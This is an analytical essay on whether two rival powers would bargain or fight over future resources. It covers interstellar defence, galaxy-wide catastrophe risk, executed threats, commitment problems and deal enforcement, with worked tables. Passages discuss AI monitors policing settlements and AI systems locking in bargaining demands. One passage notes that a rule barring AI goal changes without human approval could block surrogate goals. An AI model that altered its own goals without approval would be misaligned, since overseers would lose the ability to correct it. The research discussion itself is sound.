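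The most serious difficulty for A and B is that the defender's advantage grows with distance, and they will start close together. Between galaxies, a habitat that changes its velocity by one metre per second could be anywhere in an enormous volume by the time a beam arrives. Between neighbouring stars four light years apart, the same change shifts it by about 250,000 kilometres. Within the solar system, where light might take half an hour to go there and back, it shifts it by less than 2 kilometres.

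Wiblin acknowledges that a species living on one planet with a predictable orbit is as vulnerable as it will ever be. He thinks that in the next thousand years an alien attack is very unlikely, since none has come in the past billion, and that people could scatter habitats around the solar system in that thousand years. A rival on the same planet is a much more immediate danger. The high values of *r* in the table may describe the distant future well, but the low ones are more plausible for the years when A and B would be deciding whether to bargain.

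### More settlements, more chances of disaster

Someone might be able to destroy a galaxy even if nobody can conquer one. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) lists disasters that could spread from a single settlement to all the others. One is a self-copying machine built to hunt down civilisations. Another is vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state. If vacuum decay is possible, the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, and no known defence would stop it.

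Stone argues that if each independent settlement has even a tiny chance of starting such a disaster, with enough settlements and enough time one of them almost certainly will. Toby Ord replied with a simple model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle a dead planet, so civilisation ends only if all the planets destroy themselves in the same century or if one of them destroys the rest.

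| Settled planets | Chance that civilisation ends in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In Ord's example, the risk is lowest with six planets, and each planet after that adds more danger than protection. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but almost any similar numbers give a risk that first falls and then rises. For a civilisation of 100 billion settlements to keep its total risk to 1 per cent a century, each settlement could add only about one in 10 trillion.

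Michael St Jules objected that Stone treats the risks as too independent. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered at all, and if it can't, a trillion settlements are as safe from it as one. If there is a one in five chance that it can, the risk to a million planets in the first century falls from 63 to 13 per cent, and the total risk can never exceed 20 per cent, however long they last. Each safe century would also be some evidence that the danger isn't real. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, varying from day to day.

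Others thought people would find a way to enforce the law. A commenter called Buck suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them doing anything catastrophic. Lukas Finnveden agreed, adding that interstellar settlement is so slow and difficult that very capable AI would work out good solutions first. He also thought defence would probably beat self-copying weapons. Stone originally believed attack would always win at the limits of technology, but by 2026 had come to favour defence.

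Ord has long wanted to bind all settlements to a common constitution that forbids hostile acts, advanced weapons and improper seizures of territory. Such laws would do less to prevent accidents, so he suggests that most settlements should lack the means to cause a disaster, for instance because they contain only machines, or because their people live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside.

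Enforcement also carries risks. Stone considers a cap on how much any civilisation may own, policed by one that owns more than any other, and accepts that this enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Sending the same AI system to every star would make the settlements more predictable, but would also give them a single point of failure. A less intrusive option is a monitor that looks only for preparations for a catastrophe, raises the alarm if it finds any and deletes everything else it sees.

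A cannot solve this problem alone. Suppose A and B each own half of Ord's million planets, and A installs perfect monitors on its half. The chance of disaster in a century falls only from 63 to 39 per cent, because a disaster that starts on one of B's planets can still destroy A's. If both sides install monitors, the chance falls almost to zero. This gives A a strong reason to bargain even if it expects to win most of the territory, provided that the danger is real and B will accept inspection.

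### Burning what cannot be held

An owner who can't keep an invader out may still be able to make the invasion worthless. Sandberg points out that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could let its resources dissipate rather than surrender them. The invader would have spent resources on the campaign and gained nothing, so anyone who wanted only resources would stay away. Armies have used this scorched-earth method, burning crops and villages in front of an advancing enemy.

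In the earlier example, half of B's galaxy survived a conquest. If B could ensure that only a twentieth survived, conquest would be worth 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of what B had. When attack and defence cost the same, B would then need to spend about 4 per cent of its galaxy on defence instead of 29.

That is cheap as long as nobody tests it. If an attacker does, because it misjudges B or wants B's galaxy destroyed anyway, about nine-tenths of the galaxy is lost to everyone. B saves a quarter of its galaxy for certain and risks nine-tenths of it, so the policy is worth having only if the chance of a test is below about 27 per cent. (This assumes that the larger defence would have deterred every attacker.)

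It may also be hard to carry out. Once an invader has won, B gains nothing by burning what is left, so B would probably have to hand the decision to machines in advance, and a false alarm could then set them off. The burning also has to be fast. B would have about 280,000 years to act after seeing a projectile launched at 90 per cent of light speed, and in that time a star like the Sun gives off only about one part in 18,000 of its remaining light. As in the race for space, B's success would depend almost entirely on how quickly it could turn the star itself into energy.

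### Spending early for fear of theft

A power that fears losing a stock of resources also has a reason to use it up early. How much this wastes depends on how much more the resources would be worth if they were saved for later.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that energy could support vastly more computing if it were saved until the universe is colder. All computers make occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing information. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the same energy can erase more bits in colder surroundings. The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands over the next 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will fall to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees and then stay there. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. The energy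 in the Earth's mass could then power more computing than burning the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why nobody has seen any aliens, who may be sleeping until the universe is cold enough.

The practical gain would be smaller. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic system would run at about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, a temperature the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule would still power about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

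Waiting that long makes sense only if the owner's resources are very secure. If an owner has a fixed chance each year of losing everything, and cares only about the average result, waiting for the 300-million-fold gain is worthwhile only if that chance is below about one in 14 billion. For the full 10³⁰-fold gain, it must be below about one in 20 billion. An owner with a one in 10 billion chance of loss each year should therefore start spending now. Sandberg and colleagues accept that danger is a good reason to value the future less, but they expect mature civilisations to have removed most of it. They suggest leaving machines on guard, with enough spare copies to survive accidents.

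Theft is only a transfer if B saves the stock it steals from A. But if A spends the stock early so that B can't steal it, the computing lost by not waiting is a deadweight loss. If A and B each used up a tenth of their holdings this way, they would lose almost exactly a tenth of the prize, whether waiting multiplied the value of the rest by 300 million or by 10³⁰.

But the multiplier may be a mistake. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the scarce resource is order, meaning how far matter is from equilibrium, and that one bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a computer has to release its disorder into the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can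 power the erasures and move the disorder into the cold body.

On this view, waiting for a colder background brings no benefit until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the order in it. Bennett and colleagues doubt that waiting would help even then in a more realistic model of the universe.

If Bennett and colleagues are right, A and B could use most of their resources now and lose little, as long as they did it carefully. Haste would still be wasteful because, they note, each step of a computation creates more disorder the faster it runs. An owner who ran every step in a tenth of the time would create ten times as much of this extra disorder. Bennett and colleagues' argument also gives rivals another reason to race. Even cold, inert matter can be used to build containers that trap background radiation while the radiation is still relatively warm, so a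 civilisation gains by seizing that matter too.

### What a bargain would save

A treaty could save A and B much of what they would otherwise devote to defence against each other. The saving again depends on the ratio of the resources needed for attack to those needed for defence, and it shrinks as that ratio rises. Suppose attack and defence need equal resources, so that each power devotes 29 per cent of its territory to defence, and a treaty with inspections would cut this to 4 per cent. The destroyed share is then about 0.26, and if A expected to end up with 0.8 of the territory, it would accept 0.59 of the prize. If attack needs ten times the resources of defence, each power devotes only 4 per cent of its territory to defence without a treaty. Even complete disarmament could then save only that 4 per cent, and A would demand 0.77 of the prize.

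Some costs would remain however A and B divided space. Both would still need guards against aliens and breakaway settlements. Inspectors could reduce the risk of a galaxy-wide accident, but couldn't eliminate it while anyone still had the means to cause one. Neither side could rely on help arriving across millions of light years, so both would probably keep the ability to burn what they owned. A treaty would give them less reason to use their resources early, but it couldn't provide the one-in-billions security that a very long wait would need.

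How A and B divide the territory also matters. If they shared every galaxy, they would remain close neighbours, and attack is easiest at close range. If each took whole clusters of galaxies, distance would protect them from the start, and the expansion of the universe would eventually isolate the clusters completely. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that this will take about 120 billion years for typical clusters. After that, neither a fleet nor a vacuum collapse could cross between them.

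## Counting threats that are carried out

War, arms races and resource races can at worst use up everything the powers might have divided. Even a defender who burns its own territory only leaves the invader with nothing. But an opponent can also spend resources on creating whatever a party most wants to prevent, which may leave that party worse off than if it had received no share at all.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She demands some of his resources and threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals if he refuses. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. If he refuses and she goes ahead, the result is an executed threat, meaning harm that a party inflicts because someone refused its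 demand.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob loves. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this because they think a threatener usually gains more leverage by using the same resources to cause harm.

### Threats, war damage and warnings

Suppose A bombs B's power station. If A does it to cut off electricity to B's army, the bombing is ordinary war damage. If A announces beforehand that it would bomb the station in any war because B's army depends on it, the announcement is a warning, since A is describing what it would want to do anyway. But if the bombing brings A no military benefit, and A does it only because B refused to hand over a province, A has carried out a threat.

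An analyst can tell these cases apart by asking whether A would still want to bomb the station if A had never made a demand. If so, the estimate already includes the loss as war damage.

If a threat succeeds and Bob pays, the payment is only a transfer, but it can still be a disaster for him. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

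### How 1 per cent can outweigh the rest

Suppose a share *e* of all resources goes to executed threats, and each unit of resources spent this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If all the other resources are spent well, the net value is

(1 − *e*) − *ke*.

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume *e* is 1 per cent and compare weights of 1 and 100. The table adds a weight of 10 and the share of resources at which harm would cancel all the good.

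| Weight of harm (*k*) | Net value when *e* is 1% | Share that cancels all the good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 | 0.99% |

With a weight of 100, the destroyed share is 1.01, slightly more than the whole prize. Even a one in ten chance of this outcome would mean an expected loss of about 0.10.

The table optimistically assumes that the other 99 per cent of resources do as much good as they could. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value if humanity survives. If the other resources produced only a tenth of the good they could, a weight of 10 would make the total negative (0.099 − 0.10 = −0.001).

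A high weight could come from a moral view on which suffering matters more than happiness, or from terrible things needing far fewer resources than equally wonderful ones. Nobody has measured this difference in resources. The 1 per cent is only an illustration. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely and that little public work exists, partly because people fear that writing about threats will encourage them.

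The result also depends on whether a moral view puts a ceiling on value. Suppose a tenth of all resources could produce all the good that counts on some view. If the view adds up goods and harms before applying the ceiling, goods beyond the ceiling can offset harms. At a weight of 10, the total of 0.89 is still far above the ceiling of 0.10, so the threats don't reduce value on this view, but at a weight of 100 they destroy it.

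On other views, goods and harms count separately. Once goods reach their ceiling, more of them add nothing, but every harm still counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on such a view, a future with a meaningful amount of executed threats would probably be worth zero at best. It would be worth less than zero if harms had no limit, or a much higher limit than goods. People with satiable values can therefore be very vulnerable to threats even though they are very easy to please.

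The table applies unchanged to a linear view with no ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a group with such a view would get most of what it wants from bargaining, even without threats, because two groups with linear values can rarely both make good use of the same resources.

### Why anyone would carry out a threat

Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener, who has nothing left to gain once the target has refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses this problem in a research agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation. In the standard analysis of a single encounter between rational parties, the target foresees that the threatener will back down, so nobody carries out a threat.

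The agenda gives several reasons why this might fail in practice. A party that expects further encounters may want a reputation for keeping its word. People also punish unfairness at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People typically reject very unequal splits, and AI systems that learn from people might do the same. A threatener could also make backing down impossible, for instance by handing the decision to a machine.

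The target often can't tell whether a threat is serious. In a model from *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), only the threatener knows whether it would carry out the threat. The target gives in if it would lose less by doing so than the threatened harm multiplied by the chance that the threatener is serious. Suppose B demands 0.05 of the prize from A and threatens harm that A would count as a loss of 0.50. A should refuse if it thinks the chance that B is serious is below 10 per cent. If that chance is really 8 per cent, A loses 0.04 on average by refusing, which is less than it would lose by giving in, but B still carries out the threat 8 times in 100. If A has misjudged B and the chance is really 40 per cent, A loses 0.20 on average by refusing.

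Threats can also come from incompatible commitments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either finds out. They could promise to back down if their demands proved incompatible, but each might fear that the other would exploit that promise by demanding more.

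In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni explains why looking first may not help either. If Bob inspects Alice's commitment before making his own, he is probably willing to adapt to it, so Alice can instruct her system to demand more from anyone who looks. Bob may therefore do better on average by committing without looking, even though he risks a conflict. Two systems that reasoned exactly alike might avoid the conflict, but DiGiovanni doubts that capable systems would be that similar. Even if they agreed on how to make decisions in general, they might understand the situation differently.

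Suppose looking first would guarantee Bob 0.40, while blindly demanding 0.60 would get him that amount if it succeeded and nothing if it clashed with Alice's demand. The blind demand is better if he puts the chance of a clash below one in three. If a clash would also do him harm worth 1, he should take the risk only if that chance is below one in eight. The greater harm should make Bob more careful, but he may expect it to make Alice more careful too and decide that a blind demand is safe after all. If Alice reasons the same way, both will make blind demands and clash.

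Game theorists often model such standoffs as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose A and B get 0.50 each if both are flexible. If only one stands firm, it gets 0.60 and the other gets 0.40. If both stand firm, they get nothing. When each side's probability of standing firm is the best response to the other's, each stands firm 20 per cent of the time. They then clash 4 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.04. If a clash also did each side harm worth 1, each would stand firm only about 7 per cent of the time, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.013.

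Worse threats would therefore do less damage on average if A and B judged each other accurately. DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect AI systems to do so. Their past dealings may have been much less important than the bargain they now face, and each has a reason not to learn too much about the other before committing. If A and B still stood firm 20 per cent of the time despite the greater harm, the expected loss would be 0.12.

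### What a reckless party can extract

A will concede at most the threatened harm multiplied by the chance that B will carry out the threat. If B can threaten ten times as much harm and remain equally believable, it can demand ten times as much.

In the usual case, A has a 0.8 chance of winning and fighting destroys 0.30 of the prize. A would accept as little as 0.56 and B as little as 0.14, and an equal split of what a deal saves gives A 0.71. If B will also carry out a threat when talks fail, and A counts that as a loss of 0.40, A would accept as little as 0.16. The joint gain from a deal rises from 0.30 to 0.70, but an equal split of it leaves A with only 0.51, less than it could have expected from a war without the threat. If each side could do the same harm to the other, A's share would return to 0.71. A larger total loss gives both sides more reason to settle, but the side threatened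 with the greater loss gets worse terms.

Wei Dai made a related point in the 2026 discussion about whether well-meaning parties can copy their rivals' methods. Only some parties can credibly threaten to ruin everything, or to risk doing so. In Dai's example, at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and ruin for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

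B would press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it would expect from passing. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes. A would expect 1.8 from pressing the button and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing is destroyed, but B gets everything. A fair draw at the start would have been worth 2.5 to A, but B has no reason to agree to one.

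A loses because it would rather see B win than risk ruin. If A valued B's victory as little as B values A's, it would press the button and expose both to a 40 per cent chance of ruin. Ryan Greenblatt thought parties with the values he expects would find it fairly easy to negotiate their way out of a wasteful race for space. Dai replied that negotiation is easy in this game too, but the more cautious or altruistic side still does worse.

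Moral scruples can add to the disadvantage. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, argues that a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even where carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. But an enemy who knows the commander has scruples has less reason to believe the threat.

### Refusing to yield

If A never gives in and B knows it, B has nothing to gain by threatening. A doesn't have to refuse every time, though. Suppose B would gain 0.20 if A gave in and would lose 0.05 by carrying out the threat. B then loses on average if A refuses more than 80 per cent of the time. If B would lose 0.20 by carrying out the threat, A would need to refuse only more than half the time. Refusal is therefore hardest to rely on when B would lose very little by carrying out the threat, which is also when a small share of resources can do enormous harm.

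B also has to learn of A's policy in time. If A commits itself to refusing while B commits itself to punishing refusal, their commitments clash just as two demands for 60 per cent would. Some threateners may carry out their threats whatever A does, and A then suffers the full harm. If B demands 0.01 and threatens a loss of 1, giving in is as good as refusing even when there is only a 1 per cent chance that B will carry out the threat. But that calculation covers only one encounter, and a party that gives in once may attract more threats.

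### Banning threats and making them harmless

*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online introduction to the economist's book, quotes his remark that a legal penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim if it is severe and certain enough. A blackmailer who expects no payment has little reason to make the threat. A and B could similarly agree to punish both making threats and giving in to them, and to inspect each other for machines built to carry threats out.

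Powers that wanted to ban threats would first have to define them. Most legal systems already forbid threats of violence and recognise that people sometimes sign contracts under duress. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that Bob may lawfully tell Alice he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Existing laws still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests to Moorhouse and MacAskill that an objective line may be very hard to draw. A ban on every threat would also forbid ordinary deterrence and the threat of penalties needed to enforce the ban.

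Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether everyone would accept an effective ban and whether it would last. B may want compensation for giving up threats it expects to profit from, so A could end up paying for the ban much as it would have paid B directly. AI could make the terms easier to enforce by allowing contracts that nobody can break, but B could use the same technology to bind itself to carrying out a threat.

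The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on ways to reduce the harm from failed bargaining without changing what either side demands. One is for a power, A, to give its bargaining AI an additional "surrogate" goal of preventing something harmless, with slightly higher priority than A's real concerns. Its rival, B, then does better by threatening the harmless thing, so if talks fail, B carries out a threat that A doesn't mind. The two sides could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

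Either side might demand more once failing to reach a bargain is less frightening, so each would want proof that the other had not raised its demands. Developers could also rule out such arrangements by accident. If they forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war has killed everyone who could approve it. The Center thinks advanced AI systems will probably use these methods anyway, but is not confident enough to leave the matter to them.

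Even if the methods work, they do not change the balance of bargaining power. In the example with the added threat, A would still get only 0.51 of the prize, but it would no longer risk losing an extra 0.40 if the talks broke down.

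## Adding the losses up and testing a deal

War, arms, rushed AI and a space race all reduce the same prize. Adding the four percentages counts some value twice, because value that a war has destroyed can't be lost again in a space race. Multiplying the shares that survive each loss avoids this. If war destroys 20 per cent of the prize and arms use up 20 per cent of what is left, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the prize survives, whereas adding the losses would give 0.60.

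### Three illustrative totals

The table applies this method to three sets of inputs, which are illustrative round numbers, not forecasts. Each input is an average over everything that might follow a breakdown, so a 5 per cent loss from war could mean a one in ten chance of a war that destroys half the prize. A has a 0.8 chance of winning in every case.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
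| War | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Arms | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Rushed AI | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Space race | 0 | 1% | 30% |
| Share that survives | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Destroyed share (*d*) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Least A would accept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In the low case, A rejects a deal that gives it 70 per cent. In the middle case, it accepts 70 per cent but not 60. In the high case, it accepts half and would even accept a third.

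The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the middle case | Share that survives | Least A would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| War destroys 20% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Arms use up 20% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Rushed AI destroys 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Space race burns 30% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| A's chance of winning is 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Only the change to the space race would by itself make A accept an even split. The waste from that race is also the least certain input, ranging from almost nothing to nearly everything. Raising A's confidence that it would win from 0.8 to 0.9 increases its demand by about as much as raising the loss from war to 20 per cent reduces it.

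Multiplying also assumes that the losses are independent. Suppose war and rushed AI each have a 20 per cent chance of destroying everything. If they are independent, 0.64 of the prize survives on average. If the same crises always cause both, 0.80 survives on average, because both disasters happen in the same 20 per cent of cases.

### Paths that exclude each other

A breakdown can lead to war, an armed peace or an open race, and an analyst who counts all three in full will greatly exaggerate the loss. Suppose a breakdown has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a war that destroys 40 per cent of the prize, a 60 per cent chance of an armed peace that uses up 20 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of a race that wastes 30 per cent. The average loss is 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.26, and A wants at least 0.59 of the prize. If the analyst instead multiplied the three surviving shares, as if all three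 paths happened, only 0.34 of the prize would appear to survive. B might then offer A 0.27, less than half of what A needs.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a deal's running costs. In the middle case, a 70/30 split of an undamaged prize gives A 0.70, slightly more than the 0.68 it expects from a breakdown. But if inspections and leftover arms use up 5 per cent of the prize, A's share falls to 0.665 and A refuses. The split works only if running costs stay below about 3 per cent. In the low case, running costs above 3 per cent rule out every split, because the deal would then use up more of the prize than a breakdown would.

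The risk that a deal will collapse has little effect on the share A needs, provided that A's odds are still 0.8 when it happens. With running costs of 5 per cent, A needs 71.5 per cent of what remains if there is no risk of collapse, and 72.4 per cent if the risk is one in five. The difference is small because a collapse leaves A with the same fight it could have had at the start.

### The same test for four kinds of party

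Which losses count depends on what A cares about. The table uses the same 0.8 odds and illustrative losses based on the figures for war, arms, AI and space, before any running costs. The last column shows the most equal split A would accept out of 70/30, 60/40 and even.

| What A values | Largest loss from a breakdown | Value of a breakdown to A | Most equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, mostly over the next few decades | Disaster from rushed AI | 0.73 | None of the three |
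| A hundredth of the prize, and nothing beyond it | Defeat | 0.76 | Even |
| All resources, linearly | Waste in a space race | 0.64 | 70/30 |
| All resources, linearly, with harms weighted 100 times | Executed threats | 0.44 | Even |

For the party concerned with the next few decades, war destroys 1.2 per cent, arms use up 2.5 per cent and rushed AI destroys 5.3 per cent. The arms figure is today's military share of world output, which is a high estimate of what a treaty could save. The AI figure is based on the assumption that a race raises the risk of total disaster from 5 to 10 per cent. If the race added only one percentage point, arms would become the largest loss. This party also loses from any deal that slows AI down. If it lost 2.3 per cent from a one-year delay, its demand would rise to about 75 per cent of what was left.

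A party with linear values can almost ignore repairable war damage and the next few decades of military spending. It loses 0.1 per cent to the risk of extinction in war and 5.3 per cent to rushed AI. The space race adds 15 per cent, based on Ord's 30 per cent chance that most of the resources are wasted. If the race wasted almost nothing, rushed AI would be this party's largest loss, and it would demand a share of 0.76. If the race wasted 15 per cent and the powers also had to use a quarter of their territory to defend it, the party would accept an even split.

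Two parties with linear values can rarely gain much from a deal beyond what it saves from destruction. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but follow different gods. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, but each could probably gain more by trading with her.

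A, the satiable party in the table, needs only a hundredth of the prize, and that much would survive nearly any arms race or space race. Its main worry is losing to B. That loss is a transfer, so it doesn't count towards *d*, but a deal can remove it by securing A 1 per cent of the prize, because A has no use for the rest. A deal with more than a 24 per cent chance of leaving A with nothing would be worse for it than fighting.

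Few real parties are so easy to satisfy, and milder forms of risk aversion have much weaker effects. In an example from Forethought's 2026 essay, two parties each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units of resources or 25, and each values resources by their square root. To each of them, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 56 units. Sharing would give each 62.5 units, so each would give up only about a tenth of its share to avoid the gamble.

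Differences between the parties can also make a deal worthwhile even when a breakdown would destroy nothing. In another of the essay's examples, Annie values each additional unit of resources equally, while Bob values each tenfold increase equally. Each will have 100 units if the future turns out rich and 10 if it turns out poor, and the two futures are equally likely. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. Her average rises from 55 units to 66, while Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5.

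For the party that weights harms heavily, the table takes the linear case and adds a one in five chance that a hundredth of all resources goes to executed threats. At a weight of 100, this lowers the average value of a breakdown by 0.20. If the chance were 64 per cent, a breakdown would be worth nothing to this party, and it would accept even a tiny share in a deal that prevented the threats. But it should bargain over more than its own share, because B could use its half to cause harm without threatening anyone. The 2026 essay suggests that early deals could restrict what owners do with their resources, including building weapons and doing things that others regard as major wrongs.

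### A promise that B cannot make

A deal that passes these tests can still fail if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.8 now but will fall to 0.5 when B's AI projects catch up. In Powell's model, they divide an income that arrives every period, and a war would settle the division for good.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.8(1 − *d*) of the income. If it waits, B will soon be able to expect 0.5(1 − *d*) from fighting and will refuse to take less. The most A can then keep is 1 − 0.5(1 − *d*). A does better by fighting now if

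0.8(1 − *d*) > 1 − 0.5(1 − *d*),

which is true when *d* is below 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. More generally, the declining side fights if the shift in the odds, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is greater than *d*.

The middle case, with a *d* of 0.15, falls below that threshold. A expects 0.68 from fighting now and at most 0.58 from waiting. B expects only 0.17 from a war now, so it would gladly promise A 0.70 forever. But A can't rely on that promise, because once the odds are even B could get 0.42 by fighting, more than the 0.30 the deal would leave it. A loss of this size would make A accept a 70/30 split if the odds were steady, but it is too small to prevent a war when the odds are about to shift. In the high case A would wait, since fighting would bring it only 0.32.

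B could try to pay A in advance, but how much this helps depends on how quickly the odds shift. The threshold of 0.23 assumes they shift too soon for advance payments to matter much. If the period before the shift accounted for half the value of all future income, B could give A all the income from that period, and A would fight only if *d* were below about 0.05. A sudden advance in AI would leave B little time to pay, especially if most of the prize were in space, where nobody could collect it yet.

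In this example, neither side misjudges the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would act more aggressively in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

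Sharing more information would not solve the problem. Powell points out that Britain became more certain during 1939 that it could not satisfy Hitler, and that this certainty led it towards war. He also cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, in which fighters usually understand each other's strength and determination after a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

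Concessions can create the same difficulty if they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought the Winter War. Powell finds that such a concession is sure to cause a war only if it raises the recipient's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) in a single step. In the middle case that is about 18 percentage points, so A and B could trade data centres more safely in small lots than in one large transfer.

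A large advantage from striking first also makes a deal hard to keep. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that attacking first adds 0.1 to either side's chance of winning. In the middle case, A would then need 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.76, of the prize to prefer the deal to attacking, and B would need 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25. Together, they would need slightly more than the whole prize. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes wars on its own, because rivals with the same weapons have usually lived in peace for years before fighting, but it leaves less room for any other disagreement.

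The rising side can sometimes prevent the war by limiting its own growth. In the middle case, A would no longer gain by attacking if B held back enough to keep A's chance of winning above about 0.62. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. B might hesitate to hold back on AI if it feared that A would use the delay to pull further ahead.

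### Leaders who keep the gains

The calculations also assume that one person receives all of A's gains and bears all its losses. If A's leaders valued victory as much as the country does but felt only a tenth of the destruction, they would demand 0.79 of the prize in the middle case instead of 0.68. In the high case, where *d* is 0.60, they would demand 0.75 instead of 0.32.

Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure this problem by dividing a leader's share of the gains from war by their share of what the country has at risk. A ratio of 1 means the leader weighs gains and losses as the country does. A dictator who keeps most of the spoils has a higher ratio, and so does an elected leader who expects a war to win votes. The ratio can be below 1, for instance if a leader would lose office after a defeat.

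Suppose two equally rich countries are equally likely to win a war that would cost each of them 10 per cent of its wealth, and the winner would also take 40 per cent of the loser's wealth. On average, each country would gain 20 per cent of its wealth from the chance of victory and lose 30 per cent from the fighting and the chance of defeat. A country's leader wants war only if the ratio is above 1.5. The other country, if its leader is unbiased, would pay up to 10 per cent of its wealth to avoid the war. In Jackson and Morelli's model, that is enough to buy off an aggressor's leader with a ratio of up to 3. Above that, no payment acceptable to both sides prevents the war.

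A biased leader can also be useful to a country. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments can prevent wars, at least one of two countries will choose a biased leader, because an aggressive negotiator gets more out of the other side. But if the countries are uncertain about each other's wealth and power when they choose their leaders, war can result.

Two countries with unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if the recipient can commit itself to peace. If it can't, it may use the payment to become stronger and attack anyway. Jackson and Morelli suggest relying on international organisations and a country's interest in its reputation to enforce the agreement, but neither would deter a power about to dominate everyone else.

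### Using AI to check and enforce a deal

The shift in odds from 0.8 to 0.5 gives a rough idea of how strong enforcement would have to be. Suppose A and B agree on a 70/30 split in the middle case. Once the odds are even, B could threaten war and demand up to 0.58 of the prize. To deter this, a penalty would have to take about 0.28 from B. If the penalty worked only half the time, it would have to take 0.55, nearly all of the 0.58 B could hold after breaking the deal.

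A simple promise to pause AI development includes no such penalty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the rivals' incentives. Political support for limits would not remove that problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that 64 per cent of Americans polled opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. But it also reports that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit it.

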